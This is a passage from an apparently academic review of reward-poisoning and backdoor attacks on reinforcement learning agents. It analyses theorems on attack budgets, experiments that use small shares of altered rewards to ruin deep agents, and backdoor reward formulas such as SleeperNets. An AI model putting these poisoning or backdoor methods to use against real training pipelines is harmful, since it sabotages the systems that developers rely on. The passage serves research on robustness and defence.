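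The attacker needs less total perturbation if it leaves the second action's rewards alone and lowers the first's. If it subtracts 0.5 whenever the learner picks the first action, that action appears to give a reward of 0.4, and a good learner gradually stops trying it. Over T rounds, many standard algorithms try an action that looks worse by g on the order of (ln T)/g² times. When T grows from 10,000 to 100 million, ln T only doubles, and so does the total perturbation.

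Larger changes to individual rewards can reduce the total amount of poisoning. Subtracting 0.5 makes the first action look 0.1 worse than the alternative, so the total is proportional to 0.5/0.1² = 50. Subtracting 0.8 makes it look 0.4 worse, and the figure drops to 0.8/0.4² = 5. An attacker with a tight per-step cap may therefore need a much larger total.

Rangi and colleagues change only the rewards for unwanted actions, a rule they adopt from earlier work, including *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018). *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) also studies attackers who don't know the environment in advance.

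The reduction in total poisoning depends on whether the learner eventually stops taking actions that look bad. The Q-learner on the five-state chain never stops taking them, because it keeps making random moves. The attacker has to keep altering rewards to prevent those moves from correcting the Q-table, so the total poisoning grows in proportion to training time.

For this reason, the theorems below concern no-regret learners instead. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The best algorithms have regret of order √T, and Rangi and colleagues call them order-optimal.

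### A target policy that bounded rewards cannot force

In a bandit whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can always report 0 for unwanted actions, which makes any target action with a positive average reward look best. This can fail when there are several states, because an unwanted action may lead to a state with high later rewards, and the attacker may be unable to lower those without poisoning rewards forever.

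Rangi and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states and two-step episodes. In each state, the learner can stay or switch to the other one.

| State | Average reward for staying | Average reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever of the two states it is in. The attacker cannot change the rewards for staying, and it must keep the altered rewards for switching between 0 and 1.

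A learner that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches and then stays in the second state, it earns the altered reward for switching plus 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for switching no lower than 0, so this plan always earns at least 0.6. Therefore, no attack under these rules can make the target policy look best, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment.

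The attacker is short by 0.1 per episode. If it could raise the reward for staying in the first state by slightly more than 0.05, staying twice would earn just over 0.6 and the attack would work. But the learner would collect that bonus twice in every compliant episode that starts there, so each such episode would add about 0.1 to the total poisoning.

The example also depends on where episodes start. If every episode starts in the first state and the attacker may also change the reward for staying in the second, it can lower that reward from 0.6 to 0.2 and report 0 for every switch. Staying is then best in both states at both steps, and every altered reward lies between 0 and 1. Once the learner complies, it never visits the second state, so the extra change adds nothing to the total poisoning. The impossibility therefore holds only if some episodes start in the second state or the attacker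 is forbidden to change rewards for target actions, even in states the target policy never reaches.

Attackers who can also override the learner's actions do not face this limit. Rangi and colleagues' combined attack replaces every unwanted action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. In the example, a learner that tries to switch stays where it is, earns 0, and can earn only 0.25 on the next step, for a total of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Overriding actions without changing rewards is not enough, because trying to switch would then have the same result as staying, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the target action.

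The combined attack needs total poisoning of order √T divided by the smallest average reward for a target action. The divisor appears because a target action that gives almost no reward is hard to distinguish from an unwanted action that gives a reward of 0.

### Order √T when altered rewards have no limits

Without the range limit, an attacker can force any target policy on any order-optimal learner by changing only the rewards. Rangi and colleagues design an attack that does this with a total perturbation of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker does not need to know the environment beforehand.

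The attack makes each unwanted action so costly that no later reward can make up for it. Suppose the learner takes an unwanted action at step h of an episode with H steps. The attacker then reports

reward for the target action − ε + (H − h) × (lowest average reward − highest average reward)

Here ε is a margin that the attacker chooses and is unrelated to exploration. The last term covers the worst case, in which the target action leads only to the lowest rewards in the environment and the unwanted action leads only to the highest.

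In the two-state example, average rewards range from 0.25 to 1. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker reports a reward of 0.25 − 0.1 + (0.25 − 1) = −0.6 when the learner switches from the first state. Switching and then staying now earns −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, compared with 0.5 for staying twice. Any reward below −0.1 would have been enough, but the attack lowers it further because it doesn't take into account where each action leads.

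This excess poisoning lets the attacker skip learning how actions move the learner between states. It only has to estimate average rewards, which it does by watching training. While it is still uncertain, it uses cautious estimates that make the unwanted action look even worse. According to Rangi and colleagues, this caution multiplies the total poisoning by only about √(log T). They contrast this attack with an earlier black-box attack by Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) on several learners. The earlier attack first learns how the environment moves between states, and its total poisoning is proportional to training time.

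The bound on the total follows from the learner's regret. Under the altered rewards, every deviation from the target policy loses at least ε, so a learner with regret R can deviate at most R/ε times. If R is of order √T, so is the number of altered rewards. As in the bandit, a larger margin ε makes the changes larger but fewer.

The attacker's rule depends on the learner's actions and the attacker's own estimates, but not on the learner's Q-values. An attacker who observes the Q-values can attack the chain hundreds of times faster, but does not need them to keep the total amount of poisoning small.

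### Why the total cannot always be smaller

No attack whose total poisoning grows more slowly than √T can guarantee success against every order-optimal learner. Rangi and colleagues show this by citing a learner that would resist such an attack, BARBAR-RL by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021). Its regret is of order √T + C², ignoring logarithms, where C is the total corruption of rewards and transitions.

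Suppose C grows like T^0.4. Then C² grows like T^0.8, so the regret still grows more slowly than T. If the target policy loses a fixed amount per episode compared with the best policy, the learner can follow it in only a shrinking share of episodes, and the attack fails. If C grows like √T, then C² grows like T, and the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack.

Rangi and colleagues make this argument for attackers who can change both rewards and actions, and it also covers attackers who can change only rewards. But it describes the most resistant learner, and attacks on other learners may need less poisoning. Attacks on the bandit algorithms above need a total of only order log T.

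### Environments with shared features

The two-state example shows that some target policies are out of reach, but not how to recognise them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs. In these environments, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each action in each state. Rewards are a weighted sum of the features:

reward at step h = φ(s, a) · θ_h

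The weights θ_h are the same for all states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. Each feature vector has Euclidean length at most 1. Episodes have H steps, and rewards are not discounted. The tabular setting is a special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

Shared features restrict the attacker because they tie together the rewards for different actions. In a simple example, episodes have one step, two actions and two features, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

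| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |
| Unwanted, version A | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Unwanted, version B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.76 |

In version A, the unwanted action's reward is always twice the target action's. If the attacker leaves the target reward at 0.4, the first weight and the unwanted reward must both stay at 0.8. In version B, the unwanted action's reward also depends on the second feature, while the target action's does not. The attacker can lower the second feature's weight to about −1.07, which reduces the unwanted reward to 0 and leaves the target action ahead by 0.4.

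An attacker in version A could still report 0 whenever the learner takes the unwanted action. This would work against a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each action, but not against one that fits the weights by least squares. A least-squares learner multiplies each reward by its feature, sums the products, and estimates a positive first weight if the sum is positive. In that case, it predicts twice as much reward for the unwanted action.

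Each compliant episode adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the sum when the attacker leaves the reward alone. Changing a reward shifts the sum by no more than the size of the change, because features never exceed 1. The attacker therefore needs a total perturbation of at least 0.2 per compliant episode to stop the learner from preferring the unwanted action, or at least 4,000 over 20,000 compliant episodes, regardless of which rewards it changes.

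### The convex quadratic programme

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimization problem. The attacker looks for altered weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

- **Margin.** In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's Q-value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- **No change to target actions.** In those states, the altered reward for the target action equals the true one.
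- **Bounded weights.** At every step, the length of θ† is at most √d.

The Q-values here are the altered rewards that the learner would collect by taking an action once and then following the target policy. They are linear in θ†, so the first two constraints are linear and the third is convex quadratic. Standard software can therefore find the best possible margin, ε*, for a finite environment. The theorem is that the environment is attackable if and only if ε* is greater than 0.

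The margin constraint gives the learner an incentive to comply. Without the second constraint, the attacker would have to alter rewards in every compliant episode. The third constraint limits the size of each change, so that a few enormous changes can't make the total large.

The programme gives ε* = −0.4 for version A of the one-step example and a positive value for version B. When episodes have only one step, the programme reduces to a condition for linear bandits that Wang, Xu and Wang published in 2022.

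Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also apply the programme to the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues and report ε* = −0.1, the shortfall calculated above. This value holds only if some episodes start in the second state and altered rewards stay between 0 and 1. The third constraint does not ensure that range by itself. With two states and two actions, d = 4, so the weights may have a length of up to 2. This allows a reward of −1 for switching, which would make the example attackable.

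Whether an attack succeeds can depend on whether the definition of success covers only the states that the target policy reaches. On the five-state chain, every episode starts next to the goal, so a learner that follows the target policy moves right once and the episode ends. Moving right is already best, so under this narrower definition the chain is attackable without any poisoning, even if the learner never comes to prefer the wall at the far end. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the same outcome is a failure because the Q-table ranks the actions in the wrong order in a target state.

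### Why a positive margin is enough

If ε* is positive, the attacker can use the solution θ† in a fixed rule that leaves the reward unchanged when the learner follows the target policy and otherwise replaces it with φ(s, a) · θ†. The learner then faces an environment in which the target policy is best and each deviation loses at least ε*. As before, dividing the regret by ε* bounds the number of deviations. The attacker changes the reward by a bounded amount at each deviation, so the total perturbation grows more slowly than T.

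This argument can fail when an unwanted action leads to a state that the target policy never reaches. The Q-value for that action assumes that the learner follows the target policy from that state onwards, but another policy may earn more. If all episodes in the two-state example start in the first state, the programme places no constraint on the reward for switching out of the second state. A solution could leave that reward at 1, so a learner who switches twice would earn at least 1 instead of 0.5.

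In the tabular setting, the attacker can close this gap by lowering every reward in the unreached state. With shared features this may be impossible, because some of those rewards may depend on the same weights as the rewards for the target actions. The theorem holds if the programme also checks every state that the learner could reach by deviating.

An attacker may accept any of several actions in a state. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the programme to this case, provided that all the acceptable policies reach the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to solve the programme separately for each acceptable policy.

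### Why a negative margin makes attacks expensive

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the learner LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose value is still uncertain. They assume that an attack succeeds with total poisoning that grows more slowly than T, and derive a contradiction when ε* is negative.

If the attack succeeds, the learner takes the target actions in nearly every episode. The total perturbation divided by the number of those episodes shrinks to zero, so the learner's estimates for the target actions approach their true values. The learner also keeps choosing the target actions, so it must rank them at least as high as the alternatives. Weights that reproduce this ranking while leaving the target rewards unchanged would satisfy the programme with a margin of at least 0, up to a vanishing error, which contradicts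 a negative ε*.

The weights must also satisfy the length limit, so the proof changes the learner. The original LSVI-UCB uses a constant penalty for large weights, but the version in the proof uses a penalty that grows like √T. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that this version is still a no-regret learner, although its regret bound is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. The result therefore applies to a modified algorithm, not the "vanilla" one that their introduction names.

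The case ε* = 0 is less well supported. The detailed proof covers only negative values of ε*, and the argument for zero assumes that the attack takes the form described by the programme.

An environment is attackable only if, for every no-regret learner, there is an attack that needs little total poisoning. A single resistant learner therefore makes the environment unattackable, even if other learners in it are easy to attack. In version A of the one-step example, the attack fails against the least-squares learner but succeeds against a learner with one table entry per action, once that learner has received enough zero rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such environments "intrinsically robust", but the robustness depends on the features the learner uses.

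Where the theorem holds, watching the learner's estimates does not make more environments attackable. A fixed rule can succeed when the margin is positive, and when it is negative, no attack whose total poisoning grows slowly can succeed against the resistant learner, even if the attack adapts to what the learner has learned.

### The claimed link to the per-step cap

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write that their programme also recovers the result of Zhang and colleagues for caps above Δ3, the cap that is sufficient for the constructed fixed rule. They replace the limit on the weights with a cap Δ on each reward change and state that

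ε* = 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ)

The right-hand side is the margin that Zhang and colleagues' construction achieves. On the chain, with γ = 0.9 and a cap of 0.2, it is 2 × (0.2 − 0.1316)/1.9 = 0.072, the margin calculated earlier for that rule. But ε* is supposed to be the largest margin that any altered rewards can achieve, and one construction gives only a lower bound on that.

The largest margin on the chain is much bigger if the attacker cares only about the far end and may change any reward by up to 0.2. Suppose the attacker adds 0.2 to the reward for hitting the wall and subtracts 0.2 from every other reward. Hitting the wall then gives a reward of 0.1 each time and is worth 1 over a lifetime. If the learner leaves the far end, its best plan is to turn back, so leaving is worth 0.24. The margin is therefore 0.76, more than ten times what the formula gives.

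The formula also conflicts with the programme's ban on changing rewards for target actions. Zhang and colleagues' rule adds 0.135 to the reward for hitting the wall, which is a target action. If the attacker cannot change that reward, hitting the wall forever is worth −1. If episodes can also start in any state, the other target actions are protected too, and an attacker with a cap of 0.2 can lower the value of leaving only from 0.3851 to 0.1851. The margin at the far end is then about −1.19, while the formula gives a positive number.

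Under the ban, the attacker can keep the total small on this version of the chain only if the cap on each change is above 1.3851, more than thirteen times the cap of about 0.103 it needs when it may change every reward. An attacker with a cap of 0.2 can still force the target policy, but it must keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts.

The derivation in the appendix does not prove the formula either. It starts from the boundedness theorem, which limits how far an attacker can move a Q-value, and obtains

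ε ≤ 2Δ/(1 − γ) − 2Δ3/(1 + γ)

With a cap of 0.2 on the chain, this allows a margin of up to 3.86. The next line replaces the inequality with an equality and changes 1 − γ to 1 + γ in the first term, with no intermediate step. An upper limit on the margin does not prove that an attacker achieves any particular value.

The formula is wrong. It makes ε* negative for any cap below Δ3, which would mean that no attack could succeed with such a cap. But Zhang and colleagues present Δ3 as sufficient, not necessary, and on the chain some fixed rules succeed with caps between 0.103 and 0.132. The error does not affect the main theorem on total perturbation, which does not depend on the formula.

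### Attacking without knowing the environment

An attacker must know the environment's rewards and transitions to solve the programme. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also design a black-box attack for an attacker who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. The attack has two stages, and the altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

In the first stage, the attacker uses only the features to find weights that give target actions higher scores than all other actions. It rewards the learner according to those scores, with a correction for what each action leads to. The attacker estimates this correction from the states the learner visits. Once the estimates are good enough to guarantee that the target policy looks best, the attacker stops changing the altered rewards. The learner then follows the target policy in most episodes, and the attacker records the true rewards before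 replacing them.

In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to estimate how much worse each unwanted action must look. It then solves a second programme to find penalties that make those actions look that much worse without penalising the target actions. Because the attacker also altered the target actions' rewards in the first stage, it gradually offsets those changes by adjusting later rewards for the same actions.

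Let T₁ be the number of episodes in the first stage. Apart from logarithms, the total perturbation is at most of order

H × T₁ + d^(3/2) × H^(5/2) × S × (√(T × T₁) + T/√T₁)

where S is the number of states. A short first stage gives the attacker poor estimates, which makes the last term large. A long one leaves the learner with more misleading data and costs more in itself. Setting T₁ to √T balances the two terms in the last bracket and gives a total of order T^(3/4).

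The bound grows more slowly than T, but it is of little use for runs of realistic length. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is 200,000. Changing every reward by the full range would amount to 10T in total, and the bound only falls below that after about 1.6 × 10^17 episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants.

The guarantee also assumes that the first stage succeeds, that the second programme has a solution with a large enough margin, and that the learner recovers from the misleading data at a certain rate. If either stage fails, the algorithm labels the environment non-attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that this label means only that their construction did not work with the available data.

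### Tests on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on linear approximations. They used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features under which a task looks approximately linear. Three of the tasks were standard control problems, and the fourth was a small grid world called FrozenLake. The attacker had a different goal in each:

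- **Half-Cheetah:** make a simulated robot run backwards.
- **MountainCar:** make a car head for the hill on the left instead of the one on the right.
- **Pendulum:** make the learner hold a pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright.
- **FrozenLake:** keep the learner from reaching its goal.

CTRL's training is random, so it produces different features each time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained it repeatedly, sometimes stopping a run early, until each task had 100 representations with a positive ε* and 100 without. They then ran the white-box attack against a learner on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes.

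Success was measured in two ways. The first is whether the total perturbation after episode 500 stays mostly below a straight line fitted to the total over the first 500 episodes. The second is whether the learner ends up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each measure matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted attackable: total levels off | Predicted attackable: target behaviour appears | Predicted robust: total does not level off | Predicted robust: target behaviour absent |
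|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The programme clearly separated representations on which this attack worked from those on which it mostly failed. The target behaviour still appeared in 7 to 12 percent of robust cases, but this does not contradict the theorem, because an attacker can succeed there with total poisoning that grows in proportion to training time. Total poisoning levelled off on 5 to 8 percent of robust control representations, which is harder to reconcile with the theorem, although 20,000 episodes may be too few to show how the total grows in the long run.

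Both measures are lenient. An attacker who used 10 units of poisoning in each of the first 500 episodes and 9 in each later one would pass the first test, even though the total would grow in proportion to training time. On FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful if the learner never reached the goal, whatever the reason.

The failures on robust representations are also weaker evidence than the successes on attackable ones. The white-box attack takes its altered rewards from the programme, so it is unlikely to succeed when the programme finds no rewards that work, but a different attack might do better. In a separate experiment with 20 runs for each class, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their black-box attack and a baseline that measures distance from the target policy, total perturbation and the largest single change. They again found that total perturbation did not level off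 on robust representations.

That experiment measured how close the learner was to the target policy by comparing the weights of two neural networks. Networks with very different weights can behave identically, so a large difference in weights does not prove that the attack failed.

### From representations to the original tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the programme accurately predicts attack success in the original environments, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that the guarantee may not carry over to those environments. The experiments support the warning, because every task produced both attackable and robust representations. Half-Cheetah had the same physics and target behaviour in all 200 cases, so whether a case is labelled attackable or robust cannot depend on the task alone.

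The experimenters also collected 100 representations of each kind, so the results do not show how often a fully trained representation of Half-Cheetah would be robust. Because of early stopping, some robust representations may have been poor ones on which a learner would struggle with any behaviour. Training the learner on the same representations without an attacker would test this.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested how errors in the environment's description affect the prediction. They generated linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions and added random noise to the reward weights. When ε* was more than 0.1 away from zero, the noise left its sign unchanged in at least 98 percent of cases. When ε* was closer to zero, the sign stayed the same in 94 percent of cases at the lowest noise level and 60 percent at the highest.

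Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even a little noise in the features often did. This matters in practice because CTRL has to learn the features. A developer who wanted to certify a deep agent would have to calculate ε* from the agent's own features, which keep changing during training. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present intrinsic robustness as a complement to the arms race between new attacks and new defences, but the evidence on deep agents still comes mostly from attacking them.

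## Experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents

A deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate Q-values or choose actions. Researchers have attacked such agents in video games and simulated control tasks, where altering 1% or 2% of the rewards sometimes ruined what the agent learned. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024.

### Measuring thresholds instead of deriving them

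The thresholds for tabular Q-learning depend on value gaps, which nobody can calculate exactly for a simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds because it has infinitely many states. Even if the gaps were known, the theorems would not apply, because they cover only learners that use a table. Experimenters instead train the agent under different attack budgets and look for the budget at which its behaviour changes.

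An adaptive attacker also has to read far more of a deep agent's internal state than the eight table entries in the chain example. Zhang and colleagues define a deep agent's internal state as everything that determines its current behaviour and its next update. In a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, this includes all the network's weights and the replay buffer, the stored experience that the agent trains on. Even a small network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,610 weights.

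The attacker's success is also harder to measure. Counting the rounds in which the agent is off target requires checking its preferred action in every target state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, so the experiments measure the agent's score or its actions in the states it visits.

### A small test on CartPole

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on one deep agent, a DQN playing CartPole. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 at every step. An episode ends when the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 200 steps have passed. The agent first trained without interference until it could balance the pole for all 200 steps. It then continued training while an attacker altered its rewards to make it perform as badly as possible.

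To shrink the internal state, Zhang and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last. In the small network above, this would leave 130 trainable weights. They used TD3, as they had on the chain, to learn an attack, and compared it with a naive attacker who subtracts 1.1 from every reward.

The constant attack turns each reward of 1 into −0.1. Without discounting, balancing the pole for 200 steps then earns −20, while dropping it after ten steps earns −1. A constant penalty smaller than 1 would leave every reward positive, and balancing would still be the best policy. The threshold is therefore easy to derive for this particular rule and task.

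The agent's performance fell much faster under the learned attack than under the constant one. Zhang and colleagues show this only as curves, without giving numbers in the text. They also do not state a cap on the learned attack's reward changes, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes. The constant attack is a weak baseline because it treats every state and action alike. In the chain experiments, by contrast, they compared adaptive attacks with the best fixed rules that TD3 could find.

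Freezing all but the last layer also makes the agent less typical, because its Q-values become a linear function of that layer's weights and it can no longer learn new features. The test shows that the method can work on a simplified deep agent, but not how it would perform on one that trains all its layers.

### Training in a fictitious environment

Xu and colleagues' attacker feeds the agent rewards from a fictitious environment, without reading the agent's network. Instead of the convergence proof, they rely on the assumption that a competent agent finds a nearly optimal policy in any fixed environment, with probability at least 1 − p, and that its actions differ from the best ones by only a small average amount δ.

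The attacker saves budget by leaving rewards unchanged when the agent takes the best action in the fictitious environment. With discrete actions, the agent takes other actions on at most a fraction (1 − p)δ + p of all steps. If δ is 3 percent and p is 1 percent, the attacker alters at most about 4 percent of the rewards.

Xu and colleagues propose two attacks of this kind, both intended to make the agent perform badly:

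- **Action evasion.** The attacker picks an arbitrary policy and penalizes the agent for following it. In a maze, the forbidden direction is likely to be the only way forward at some junction, so the agent never finds the exit.
- **Action inducing.** The attacker penalizes every action except those of a randomly generated policy. This suits an open room, where an agent that avoids one direction could still reach the exit by a detour.

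On CartPole these amount to the same attack, because forbidding one of two actions induces the other.

The baseline adds a fixed amount to rewards at random times. If all episodes have the same length, this shifts every policy's expected score equally, so the ranking of policies does not change. The constant attack on CartPole is an extreme version of this baseline, and it works only because poor policies end the episode early.

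Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight tasks. They used two variants of DQN for the four tasks with discrete actions and four other algorithms, including TD3, for the four simulated robots. They limited the share of steps the attacker could alter, the size of each change and the total change within an episode. They measured the score of the best policy the agent had at any point during training, averaged over ten runs. This measure is demanding for the attacker, because an attack fails if the agent learns a good policy even once, including one it later forgets.

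The table shows their results on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Without an attack, both algorithms score about 3,500. Each altered reward changes by 25.

| Limit on altered steps | Random times, TD3 | Action inducing, TD3 | Action evasion, TD3 | Action evasion, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,452 | 3,443 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 3,072 | 2,845 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 963 | 159 | 2,220 |
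| 2% | 3,021 | 1,501 | 23 | 55 |

Action evasion has a fairly sharp threshold. Against TD3, it does moderate damage at 0.5 percent and destroys almost all of the agent's performance at 1 percent. SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, is more resistant, but its performance collapses at 2 percent. Action inducing does less damage, and its effect on TD3 is no stronger at 2 percent than at 1 percent.

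These thresholds do not carry over to other tasks or algorithms. Action evasion was much more effective than action inducing against the DDPG algorithm on Half-Cheetah, while action inducing was more effective against a DQN variant on MountainCar. Both attacks failed against the same DQN variant on LunarLander. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the algorithm cannot tell in advance which attack to use.

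Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the reward changes on tasks with discrete actions, without limiting how many rewards the attacker could alter. Small changes had little effect, and larger ones did more damage before the damage levelled off. Their theory predicts this plateau, because once a penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain from a forbidden action, increasing it further does not change the best policy.

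Flipping the sign of every reward would make the agent look for the worst policy in the real environment, but the attacker has to keep flipping rewards throughout training. When limited to 1 percent of steps, sign flipping reduced TD3's score on Hopper only to 3,157, compared with 159 for action evasion. Xu and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against sign flipping may look safer than it is.

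Knowing the task can help an attacker more than knowing the learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with VA2C-P, an attack by Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) that uses knowledge of the algorithm. On Swimmer, the agent's average score was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under VA2C-P and 14.75 under action evasion. When the attacker had an expert policy and penalized the agent for following it, the score fell to −2.16. These results cover only one task, and the agent was weak even without an attack, since a good policy scores about 120.

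### Steering the agent towards a chosen policy

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by two of the same researchers, applies the fictitious-environment idea to a specific target policy. The attacker subtracts

Δ × distance between the agent's action and the target action

from each reward. With discrete actions, the distance is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous actions, it is the straight-line distance divided by the largest possible distance between two actions. The attacker never changes the reward for an exact target action.

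The paper describes an attack by three numbers, written (ε, C, B):

- ε is the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions over the whole of training. It has nothing to do with the exploration rate.
- C is the total perturbation. In the 2022 paper, the same letter stands for the number of altered steps.
- B is the largest change to any single reward.

For this attack, the three numbers are related. The penalty is proportional to the distance, so over T training steps C equals Δ × ε × T, and B is at most Δ. Raising Δ makes the agent deviate less but increases the penalty for each remaining deviation, so C can rise or fall.

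A theorem bounds ε by δ + p and C by (δ + p) × T × Δ, where δ and p again describe how well the agent learns. It assumes that the target policy is the best policy under the altered rewards, but it does not give the size of Δ needed to make this true, which has to be found by experiment. When Δ was very small, the agent sometimes behaved almost as it would without an attack.

The measure also ignores states the agent does not visit. On the five-state chain, an agent that always prefers to move right would have an ε of about 0.05, almost entirely from random exploration. But every step would count as a round off target, because the agent has not learned to hit the wall at the far end.

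The researchers call their method the "adaptive target attack" because the penalty adapts to the distance from the target action. The attacker sees the current state, action and reward but not the agent's network. Its rule for changing rewards uses only the state and action, so the attack is non-adaptive by Zhang and colleagues' definition. In some experiments the attacker stops once the total perturbation reaches a limit. The altered rewards then depend on the agent's past behaviour, but the attacker still needs no knowledge of the network.

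The targets were a randomly generated policy, a medium-quality policy and an expert policy. Even an expert target can be harmful, because the attacker could choose one that scores well but does something the developer does not want. The table gives results for the random and expert targets in runs without a limit on the total.

| Task and cap | Target | ε without attack | ε under attack | Average change per step |
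|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 5 | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, 5 | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, 5 | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, 5 | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, 20 | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, 20 | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, 30 | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, 30 | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

(The paper labels the last column C, but the numbers equal Δ × ε, so they must be the total divided by the number of steps.)

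The attack brought the agent closer to the target in every case, but the agent did not always end up close to it. With an expert target on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the average distance was still 0.30. The agent was easier to push toward random targets than expert ones on all four tasks, perhaps because a randomly generated network often gives similar actions in different states.

Other runs limited the total change to the rewards, and the greedy attack reached this limit too soon. On MountainCar, the highest limit was an average of 0.3 per step over 240,000 steps. The greedy attack could last for only a tenth of those steps, because it changed the reward by the maximum of 3 each time. Under the targeted attack, the agent's actions stayed close to the target for much longer and drifted away only slowly towards the end.

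### Putting the budgets on one scale

The 2022 paper limits the number of altered steps and the 2023 paper reports total perturbation, but we can convert both to an average change in reward per training step. On Hopper, action evasion changes at most 1 percent of rewards by 25 each, an average of at most 0.25 per step, and this was enough to ruin TD3's performance. The targeted attack used an average of 1.6 per step for the random policy and 4.2 for the expert policy, about 6 and 17 times that maximum.

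This suggests that forcing a particular behaviour takes more poisoning than preventing good behaviour. The comparison is rough, however, because the targeted attack was tested on a different algorithm, DDPG. It also had no limit on total poisoning, so it may have used more than necessary.

To compare caps across tasks, we can divide them by the range of average rewards per step, which is the difference between the best and worst episode scores divided by the maximum episode length. The caps in both papers are roughly three to seven times this range. Xu and colleagues chose large caps because they expected that low ones might not affect learning under any attack. Their main results therefore describe attackers who make rare but very large changes, which may be easy to detect.

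The limits on the change per episode were also generous. Xu and colleagues write that they kept each limit below the difference between the best and worst scores, but by their own figures they did not do so on three tasks. The limit was 200 on MountainCar, where the difference is 100, and 500 on Acrobot, where it is 400. On CartPole, the limit and the difference were both 500.

With discrete actions, the poisoned share under the targeted attack equals ε, which ranges from 2 percent for the random target on Acrobot to 24 percent for the expert target on CartPole. With continuous actions, the agent almost never matches the target exactly, so the attacker alters nearly every reward, often by a small amount that cannot be determined from the average. We also cannot express any of these caps as multiples of the thresholds for tabular Q-learning, because the value gaps are unknown.

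More recent work is also hard to place on this scale. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) test whether total perturbation levels off, but not how much perturbation an attack needs. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Policy Contrast Attack, which poisons the stored data of deep agents that learn offline, so the attack's budget is more naturally counted in data records than in training steps.

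### Backdoors and the value of the next state

A backdoor attacker wants the agent to behave normally until a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, appears in its observation, and then to take a target action regardless of the consequences. During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of observations and changes the rewards on those steps. Backdoor attacks therefore change observations as well as rewards, but like attacks that only poison rewards, they can be non-adaptive, following a fixed rule, or adaptive, responding to the agent's progress.

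TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack, gives the agent a constant reward c for the target action and −c for any other action on steps with the trigger. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves with two examples that no constant works in every environment. In the first, another action leads to a return of more than 2c whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5, so increasing c does not help. In the second, the agent learns to take a slow route because it collects more bonuses that way, which harms its normal performance.

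Their own attack, SleeperNets, cancels whatever the agent would earn later. On a step with the trigger, the altered reward is

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × value of the next state

Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action leads to a state from which the agent earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, that state is worth 10, so the other action is worth 9. The attacker reports a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 for the other action, which reduces its value to 0. The target action earns 1 under the attack, so it becomes the best choice. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before the trigger to keep the values of ordinary states the same.

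The formula uses the value of the next state under the agent's current policy, which makes the attack adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The attacker can estimate this value without the network's weights by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the discounted rewards that followed each step.

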